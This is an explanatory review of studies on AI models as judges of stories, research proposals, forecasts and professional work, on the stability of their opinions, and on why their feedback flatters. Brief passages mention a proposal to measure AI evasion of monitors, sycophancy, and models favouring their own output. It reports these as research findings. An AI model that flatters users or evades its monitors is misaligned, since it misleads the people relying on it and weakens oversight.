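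The judge's creativity ratings also followed a different pattern from people's. People's ratings rose most strongly with their ratings for novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's rose most strongly with elaboration and showed no relationship with surprise.

A more serious problem was that the judge hardly distinguished between stories, so a writer would learn almost nothing from a top score. It gave every machine-written story full marks on six dimensions, including originality and creativity. Its average creativity score was 5.00 for these stories and 4.90 for the human ones, compared with 3.27 and 3.16 from people.

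The judge, Llama, scored the machine-written stories higher on all eleven dimensions, while people saw a clear difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration. Llama had not written any of the stories, so a preference for its own writing can't explain its scores. Translation may explain part of the contrast. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the human stories in Italian translations by Gemini 3 Pro. The translations may have corrected some of the writers' mistakes, which were still in the text that Llama scored.

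Judge models don't always favour machine-written text. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that their best judge gave human-written plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and machine-written ones 2.02. The quality gap may have been wider than in Tutone and colleagues' study, which used amateur stories and newer models, because Lu and colleagues' human examples included film synopses. They also found that a judge's repeated ratings of the same item were consistent only 40% of the time over three runs, which limits how closely its ratings can match anyone else's.

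Simpler automatic measures are no substitute for human judgements of creativity. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording does not already appear on the web. In Tutone and colleagues' study, its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows why unusual wording isn't enough. GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is new, but a professional writer judged that it didn't fit the passage. For the quarter of phrases with the rarest wording, 91% of writers' ratings were "not creative".

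### How much experts disagree

A model can't agree with all the experts when they disagree with one another. Saakyan and colleagues had 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction by people and models, and mark whether individual phrases were novel and whether they fitted the context. About three writers read each passage. Their agreement looks high, with a kappa of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit.

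But this version of kappa assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, so a value of 0.78 means that two writers gave the same answer for 89% of phrases. Only 7% of the answers were "novel", and two writers who each applied that label at random to 7% of phrases would agree about 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²). Ordinary Cohen's kappa would therefore be only about 0.15. Saakyan and colleagues avoided Cohen's kappa because it can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare, which is a fair concern. Even so, most of the agreement was on phrases that neither writer called novel.

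The figures for the phrases with the rarest wording support this reading. Writers gave about 350 "creative" verdicts to about 290 different phrases, so most of those phrases seemed creative to only one writer.

This makes the models' results on the same passages hard to judge. Saakyan and colleagues had models pick out the phrases that at least one writer had called novel. They scored these picks by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a model's picks that a writer had also marked and the share of the writers' phrases that the model found. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100, compared with 10 for random picks. For phrases that didn't fit, it scored about 14, compared with 2 for random picks. A perfect score would require predicting every writer's personal reactions, and the study doesn't report what another professional writer would score. Still, the gap between the two tasks suggests that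 models find striking phrases more easily than awkward ones.

Judgements of whole stories raise the same difficulty. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used 48 stories that three experts had each assessed with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the story was original and free of clichés. GPT-5's answers correlated with those of individual experts at only 0.24, even after it had seen an example of the expert's judgement. It was also much harsher, answering yes in only 26% of the cases where the expert had. Llama made the opposite error, giving near-perfect scores. A model's praise or criticism therefore means little unless the reader knows how generous that model usually is.

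The paper says that experts often disagree but doesn't give the correlation between their judgements. If it were 0.36, about the same as between people judging Mukherjee and colleagues' language and hallucination criteria, GPT-5 would be at two-thirds of the human level.

Disagreement among people therefore explains much of the gap between a model's score and a perfect one. On the language criterion, a model's correlation with a person was 0.21, compared with 0.36 between two people. Human disagreement accounts for about four-fifths of the model's gap from a perfect correlation of 1. The remaining 0.15 is a real shortfall, and it is large relative to the 0.36 correlation between people.

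This explanation is less convincing for WritingPreferenceBench. Ying and colleagues kept only pairs on which most of the annotators agreed. This rule means that an annotator's own preference matched the final label at least two-thirds of the time on average. The annotators' scores produced the labels, so this isn't an independent measure of human accuracy. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6. But the average general model did little better than guessing on texts that trained readers could tell apart.

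Some results show models' judgements matching expert taste more closely. Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of passages imitating famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a model, and had it count the novel phrases and the phrases that didn't fit. Three expert writers had already said which passage they preferred. When a pair was otherwise evenly matched and one passage's novelty count was one standard deviation higher, an expert had about a 65% chance of preferring that passage, rather than 50%. The count of phrases that didn't fit did not predict the experts' choices. Because only one passage in each pair was by a person, the novelty count may partly have measured which one that was.

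Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues report the highest agreement with individual experts. They trained small models to predict each expert's answers, and the correlations reached 0.52 to 0.61, more than double GPT-5's. But the method relies on a score calculated from the expert's written explanation of the verdict, and the paper doesn't make clear how to get that score for a story the expert hasn't yet written about. If the test used the explanations, they gave the models a strong hint about the answer. Models with up to 3 billion parameters reached correlations of only about 0.11 to 0.17 when they received only the story, the question and the expert's identity, and had to write both a verdict and an explanation.

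## How well models judge research plans and professional work

A research plan can be tested by carrying it out, whereas no later event can show whether a story is good. Researchers have therefore scored models' judgement of research against both experts' preferences and actual results, and models have done much better against results.

### Choosing the better proposal

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the research proposals that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, which were about AI safety. One was to measure whether an AI system becomes better at evading its monitors when it can observe how they behave.

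Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, the figure was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence.

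To get clear answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs involving 50 proposals. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate is noisier because the two proposals' scores often came from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

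Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Ninety-two pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of a share p measured on n pairs is √[p(1 − p)/n], which for Fable 5 gives:

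√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.051

Fable 5's rate of agreement with researchers has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, or two standard errors either way. The rate at which researchers agree with one another, estimated from 85 pairs, has an interval of about 68% to 86%. The 17-point gap between the two rates has an interval of about 4 to 30 points, so Fable 5 probably agrees with researchers less often than they agree with one another, but the gap could be small or very large. The real intervals are wider, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent when the average proposal appears in nearly four pairs.

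Fable 5's 60% is also the highest of 19 scores. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The models' answers probably overlap, which makes a 60% score by luck less likely. Fable 5's score also rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. The result is still only weak evidence that Fable 5 has any of the researchers' judgement.

Models made some of the errors by misapplying the instructions. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and the scoring guide told researchers and models not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Judging from its overall score, it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models relied on the question in 42% of their explanations,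 and removing it from the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points.

One objection to the comparison is that neither side had enough time or tools to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. The models wrote at most a few thousand words of reasoning on average, apparently without a web search. The models also had no discussion. They did worse than researchers who had talked the proposals over with a colleague, but this doesn't show that they are worse than one researcher reading alone.

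More time would resolve only some of the researchers' disagreements. According to Baig and colleagues' analysis of the discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, 9% because someone didn't know of relevant earlier work and 6% because the text was confusing. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, which only an experiment could settle. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which even an experiment might not settle.

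### Spotting a flawed plan

A narrower task is to judge whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis, regardless of how appealing the idea is. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference to proposals without results. They used 641 papers that reviewers had scored high for soundness and 458 that reviewers had scored low, and left out papers with middling scores. Twelve models, the newest from early 2026, had to classify each proposal as sound or unsound.

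On average, the models approved 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound plans but only 36% of the sound ones.

The stricter instruction mostly changed how often the models approved a plan, and on average did not make them better at telling good plans from bad. A judge can be scored by averaging the share of unsound plans it rejects and the share of sound plans it approves, so one that guesses or approves everything gets 50%. The models averaged 59% with the ordinary instruction and 58% with the strict one. But Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every plan.

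The reviewers had an advantage over the models because they had read the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results, one researcher per plan. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound.

The paper doesn't report how often the researchers agreed with the reviewers, but its percentages are precise enough to work out the counts. The researchers agreed with the reviewers on 260 of the 327 plans, or 80% (kappa 0.53). The table compares them with the models on the same plans, using the reviewers' scores as the answer key.

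| Judge | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans approved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 92% | 58% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 83% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 56% | 64% |
| Average of 12 models | 35% | 84% | 59% |
| Average of 12 models, strict instruction | 84% | 27% | 55% |

The researchers did better than every model, but the best model was only six points behind. Where the models were too lenient, the researchers were too strict, rejecting 42% of the plans that reviewers had scored as sound. Some of those plans may have looked better to the reviewers because the reviewers had seen the experiments succeed. So the models' leniency is a larger problem than their difficulty telling sound plans from flawed ones, although the average model is also well behind the researchers on that.

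Models do detect glaring flaws. When Ho and colleagues introduced severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model's objection that an experiment doesn't test the hypothesis is therefore worth taking seriously, but its approval is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

### Designing experiments and learning from them

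*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores models on the results of the experiments they design. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result. The model then designs another, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI systems, or 120 hours have passed. The coding agent is the same in every run, to separate the model's choice of experiments from its ability to write code.

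For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each could spend 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt at each as the standard.

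They measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed / processor hours the model needed

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven of the eight problems, and refused the other one. Its runs cost an average of $282, while the experts' runs cost an average of $9,123.

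The multiplier measures efficiency, and the quality of the final results has improved more slowly. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled about every 15 months.

The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models succeeded mostly by combining or adjusting known methods. None of the 540 model submissions examined, all final versions, had a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

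### Forecasting

Forecasts can also be checked against outcomes, but a forecaster can't run experiments on next year's election. Even so, models have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between AI systems and ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. The AI team's score against the professionals, where zero is a tie, had been −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.3 in spring 2026.

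The result doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every AI system. The choice of system also matters a lot, as a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

AI systems have also done well in other forecasting contests. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. An AI system led the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

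An ordinary chatbot may not forecast this well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the best systems are usually specialised ones from forecasting companies, and that general models are about six months behind them.

Alexander also points out that good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many personal decisions depend on conditional forecasts. The writer who is thinking of leaving her job needs to know how likely she is to sell a novel if she leaves and if she stays. She can only leave or stay, so she will never learn whether the forecast for the other choice was right.

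### Professional work and a model's own output

Most professional work isn't scored automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and people graded the results. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

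Many of the failures on research tasks were failures of judgement. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A plausible reason is that a model judges a draft by much the same standards it used to write it, so it misses the same weaknesses both times. If a model rewrites a writer's opening paragraph and then says the new version is better, that is weak evidence that it is.

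This bias can't explain the results on research proposals. In the test by Baig and colleagues, Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. Ho and colleagues used plans by human researchers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted in nearly the original wording. Models from several companies still approved most of the unsound plans.

### Whether feedback explains the difference

One explanation for these findings is that models judge well where results provide feedback, and that the field and the difficulty of the task matter much less. The field can't be the main cause, because the tests by Baig, Ho and Jaffe and their colleagues all concern AI research, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance at choosing between safety proposals, but on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems its multiplier was 1.12, about level with the best experts. Difficulty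 is harder to rule out, since nobody has measured it on a common scale. But designing a series of experiments seems at least as hard as choosing between two proposals that researchers had scored far apart.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback more directly by changing those same four problems so that the models were told their submissions would be scored, but not what the scores were or how they were calculated. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The explanation predicts these drops, but with only four problems neither was statistically significant. The experts had also seen their scores, which makes the comparison unfair to the models. In almost every run, the model adapted by building its own test, which worked better for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.5.

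AI systems' success at forecasting may come from feedback from past outcomes, which developers can use to train their systems and select the best ones. Feedback during the task can't explain it, because a forecaster gets no result before answering. If past outcomes are the reason, models should also improve at other judgements once developers have enough outcomes to train on.

Several findings count against the explanation, or at least against a simple version of it:

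- Predictions of experimental results can be mediocre even though the results are easy to check. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models had closed only about half the gap between repeating the previous score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This is less damaging than it looks, because publications show what researchers chose to do, and a good idea that nobody tried would score badly.
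- People's choices can also teach a model to judge. The small reward model that did best in Ying and colleagues' writing test had no later result to learn from.

A different explanation is that models judge well where textbooks set out the standards. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Textbooks explain how to design a study but give much less guidance on which questions are worth asking. The feedback explanation fits this result equally well, because flaws in a design tend to show up sooner than a poor choice of question.

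The tests also differ in how much work they allow. The models Jaffe and Sherburn tested could reason for days, while those Baig and colleagues tested wrote a few thousand words at most. Extra effort probably doesn't fully explain the different results, since Fable 5 was the only model that consistently judged proposals better when it reasoned for longer. But nobody has given a model days, a search tool and a small budget for trial experiments before asking it to choose.

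Forecasts are also scored against what happens, whereas a test of agreement with experts marks a model down for disagreeing with them even when the model is right. Some of the models' apparent weakness could therefore come from the experts' mistakes, but this is unlikely to explain much, because the models' scores are near random and their answers change with the order of the proposals.

Carrying out the 50 proposals would show whether the researchers or the models had favoured the ones that worked, but the computing could cost up to $3 million. Baig and colleagues based their proposals on human-written ones that each allow four months and up to $15,000 of computing a month, and this estimate assumes 50 similar projects.

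## Whether a model's opinions stay the same when the question is reworded

Experiments can eventually show which research plan was better, but they can't settle whether loyalty matters more than fairness or whether taxes are too high. Researchers can still check whether a model gives the same answer when the question is reworded or its options are reordered. If the answer depends on which option came first, readers can learn little about the question from it.

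### What a stable opinion requires

A model with a stable opinion should give the same answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it without changing its meaning, or lists the options in a different order. Its answers should also be transitive, meaning that if it rates lying as worse than stealing, and stealing as worse than disloyalty, it should rate lying as worse than disloyalty. Changing an answer for a good reason doesn't count against stability. For example, lying to a burglar may be more acceptable than lying to a friend.

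Rewording a question doesn't easily change a model's answer about a well-known fact, because the right answer is much more likely than the alternatives. Suppose a model's odds for the year of the San Francisco earthquake are 99 to 1 in favour of 1906. If a new wording doubles the odds of a wrong year, they become 99 to 2, and 1906 is still by far the most likely answer. Now suppose the odds on a political statement are 55 to 45 in favour of "agree". A wording that doubles the odds of "disagree" makes them 55 to 90, so "disagree" becomes the most likely answer.

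A model gives the earthquake's correct date a higher probability than other dates because the training documents agree on it, whereas they support both sides of many political arguments. If it never learned an obscure fact, such as the deputy recorder's name, it may give several surnames similar probabilities, so rewording the question can change its answer as easily as it changes an opinion.

### The same changes on facts and opinions

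Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested this on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions. The factual sets cover academic subjects, school science and cultural knowledge. The opinion sets are the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. Models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) had to choose one option each time. The researchers switched off random variation in the models' answers, so any change came from the prompt.

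They made seven kinds of change and calculated a consistency ratio for each question:

consistency = number of versions that got the most common answer / number of versions

Suppose a model is given the statement "Cities should build more public libraries" in eight layouts. It answers "agree" five times, "strongly agree" twice and "disagree" once. Its consistency is 5/8, or 0.625. This measure treats "strongly agree" and "disagree" as equally large changes from "agree", which may make opinions look less stable than they are.

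| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Reworded instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

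Opinions were less stable on average, but mostly because of how the options appeared on the page. Synonyms rarely changed either kind of answer.

The figures for option order are the least trustworthy. On a factual question, the most common answer is at least as common as the right one, so consistency can't be lower than accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 would mean the models answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly when the options were reordered, and models from these families usually do much better than that. The analysis may have compared the letters the models chose instead of the options those letters stood for, which would make a model that always picked the same option look inconsistent. The paper describes how substituted labels were converted back to the original options, but it is unclear whether the same was done after reordering.

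If option order is excluded, the averages are 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for opinions. The gap shrinks from about six points to five, so the main finding still holds. It is less clear how far it applies to ordinary use, because the models couldn't answer "it depends", as many chatbots would if allowed. Kamal and colleagues also name only the model families, not the versions or sizes, so the results may not describe the best models of 2026.

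### Stronger models on moral and medical dilemmas

The nearest tests of stronger models use different questions. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two briefly described wrongs was worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. They worked out how each model ranked the seven kinds at each level, then repeated the test with the order of every pair reversed.

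Reversing the pairs changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in three of its six cases. In one of Grok's rankings, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

This is a strict test, because there are 5,040 ways to rank seven wrongs, and swapping two that are almost equally bad counts as a change. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues point out that people's moral choices depend on order too. But near-ties are unlikely to explain a reversal as large as Grok's.

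Averaging can hide this instability. Suppose a model picks physical harm as the worse wrong 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The 60% average looks like a mild preference, but the model favours a different answer in each order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six levels, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings it came from.

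Models have been much steadier on medical dilemmas. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 50 written cases. Each case had two medically reasonable recommendations, such as discharging a psychiatric patient or holding him against his will. Each model advised on each case ten times, in its own words and with random variation switched on. A typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases.

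The 25 physicians who took the same test were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation had more than 70% support. The models were no less consistent on the cases that split the physicians (average correlation −0.005), so a model's consistency doesn't indicate that competent people agree.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports much less stability. The two models it tested changed their answers to over half of the subjective questions across five identical runs, even at a setting with little randomness, but stayed highly consistent in mathematics. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain why their results differ. The medical cases also offered only two options, which leaves less room for an answer to change.

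### Whether larger models are more consistent

*Utility Engineering* (2025) made the best-known case that models develop coherent preferences as they grow. Larger models chose more decisively between pairs of outcomes. They were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and such cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that these preferences persisted when the questions were rephrased or translated into seven languages, but argues that they shift with the setting in which people use the model.

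*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses a harder test on a subset of the same outcomes. A model that would rather protect a forest than build a museum should still choose the forest if the protection becomes stronger. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passes a comparison if it chooses each version at least as often as any worse one.

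| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Larger models didn't reliably do better. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored above 60% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, although GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

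The pass rate is flawed because a model that always chose the forest, no matter how weak the protection, would pass every time. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from version to version. With reasoning, only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable trend, the lowest share of any model tested. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but reduced the share of comparisons with a reliable trend. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models becoming more one-sided.

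Both studies could be right if larger models rank outcomes consistently only when the outcomes are very different. The effect of model size is also hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate large ones. Neither study covers long conversations, in which models tend to drift from their usual persona, according to research reviewed in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026).

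### Preferences about things that don't matter

Models also have regular preferences when there is nothing to have an opinion about. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers, first names and invented city names. They presented each pair in both orders and worded the question in 50 ways, such as "Which of these two names would you champion?"

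All five models chose the higher number in 70–79% of pairs. They also favoured names that were more popular among babies born in 2020, and mostly preferred names that began with a vowel. The paper's title refers to the finding that people match the soft-sounding "bouba" to round shapes and "kiki" to spiky ones, and the models leaned towards the softer sounds. If a writer asks for help naming a heroine born in the 1880s, the suggestions may reflect some of these preferences as well as any knowledge of the period.

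The order of the options affected some models much more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, while the other four did so 51–57% of the time. But GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two city names only 39% of the time, so a correction for order that works for one kind of question could make answers to another kind worse.

The wording also affected the choices. When asked which item it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in alphabetical or numerical order. Other wordings shifted the choices for no obvious reason.

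Blumer and colleagues also estimated what share of the choices they would have to reverse to get a consistent ranking. When they took the majority choice across all 50 wordings, the share was 7% for names and 17% for numbers. For individual wordings, the share for numbers ranged from 0.2% to about a third. The wording about putting a number first gave the most consistent choices, probably because the model took it as a request to sort the numbers, which has a right answer.

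### How similar different models' answers are

Some of these preferences appear in models from several companies, so asking a second model isn't like asking a second person. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor about time or a description of a phone case. Each of 25 models answered 100 requests 50 times, and software scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the closest. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, and some shared phrases word for word.

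These scores are less striking than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high even if their ideas differ. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues used as their main threshold for close similarity. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to 0.1, but they describe that comparison only as a reference for the scale.

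Some of the effect remains. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In the critics' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also tend to compare time to a river.

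Models that use similar metaphors don't necessarily have similar values. Chandak and colleagues found that models differed considerably in how they weighed a patient's wishes against other values, such as avoiding harm. When models from different companies do agree, one possible reason is that they share training text and habits, which may also explain why judge models share blind spots.

### What shapes a stated opinion

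The mix of views in the training text probably affects how consistent a model's opinions are. With reasoning, the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested passed 89% of comparisons about life and species, but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement in what people have written. That is plausible but untested. The flaw in the pass rate could also explain the difference, because a model that prefers saving lives to almost any other outcome will choose every version of that outcome and pass.

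Post-training can make the model sound more certain than people are. Suppose six people out of ten find a joke offensive. Developers often reduce the ten answers to a single label, "offensive", which leaves the disagreement out of the training data. Lu, Ji and colleagues argue in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) that this practice leads to overconfident answers. The practice may help explain models' firm verdicts on cases that divided physicians. Sycophancy can also pull an answer towards whatever view the user has revealed.

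Developers' rules affect whether a model gives an opinion at all. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a rule against volunteering political opinions. Claude should hold back "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do" (quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write some of the training data.

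OpenAI updated its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values that now organise the rules, including faithfulness to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new text's warning that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If the writer asks whether to leave her job, the model may raise consequences she has overlooked but should leave the decision to her.

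Companies also set rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. In Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test measures political balance, so a model could score well by reliably declining to take sides and still give unstable answers when a survey forces it to choose.

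### Whose opinion it is

The medical dilemmas are the best evidence for treating an answer as the model's own view, if "view" means only a dependable tendency to choose one way. Most models made consistent recommendations, and ten of the twelve gave measurably unequal weight to the four values in the test. Priorities also differed between models, more than they should have if each model were simply summarising common opinion.

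A model's answer is more likely to reflect common views when most people agree. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, the four models whose average rankings were transitive ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people had in an earlier study. But when physicians split almost evenly, a model that makes the same recommendation ten times out of ten leaves out the disagreement that a good summary would report.

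When a model's answer changes with the order of the options or a trivial change in layout, the best explanation for the answer is the prompt. This should also be the default assumption about a single answer to a close question, because one answer can't show whether a different order would have reversed it.

Suppose a writer pastes in two opening paragraphs and asks which is better, then swaps their order and asks again. If the model picks whichever comes first both times, she has learned nothing about the paragraphs. If it picks the same paragraph both times, and names the other when she asks which is weaker, it probably has a stable preference between them. Consistency doesn't make the preference a good one, since models also choose higher numbers fairly reliably.

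## Feedback on a person's work or conduct, and why it flatters

A writer who asks a model for feedback on her draft usually wants three things: a list of errors, suggestions for changes and a verdict on whether the story is good. Models are good at finding errors. Their suggestions can help, but it is harder to show that they improve the work. Their verdicts are the least reliable, especially when the user asks about her own work or conduct, because training tends to make models sycophantic.

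### Finding errors

Researchers plant known errors in finished papers to learn how many a model misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had general models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, for about 30 cents a paper. One of the commercial tools caught the fewest, 30. Litvak used fairly subtle errors because the first set was too easy for the models.

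Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper should have included. In one case he had removed the authors' statement that they had reported every measure they took, and none of the systems raised the possibility that some measures had been left out. Noticing an omission requires knowing what should be there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. A model reading a story is therefore probably more likely to notice that a brother who has died appears again on page nine than that the story never explains why the heroine distrusts him.

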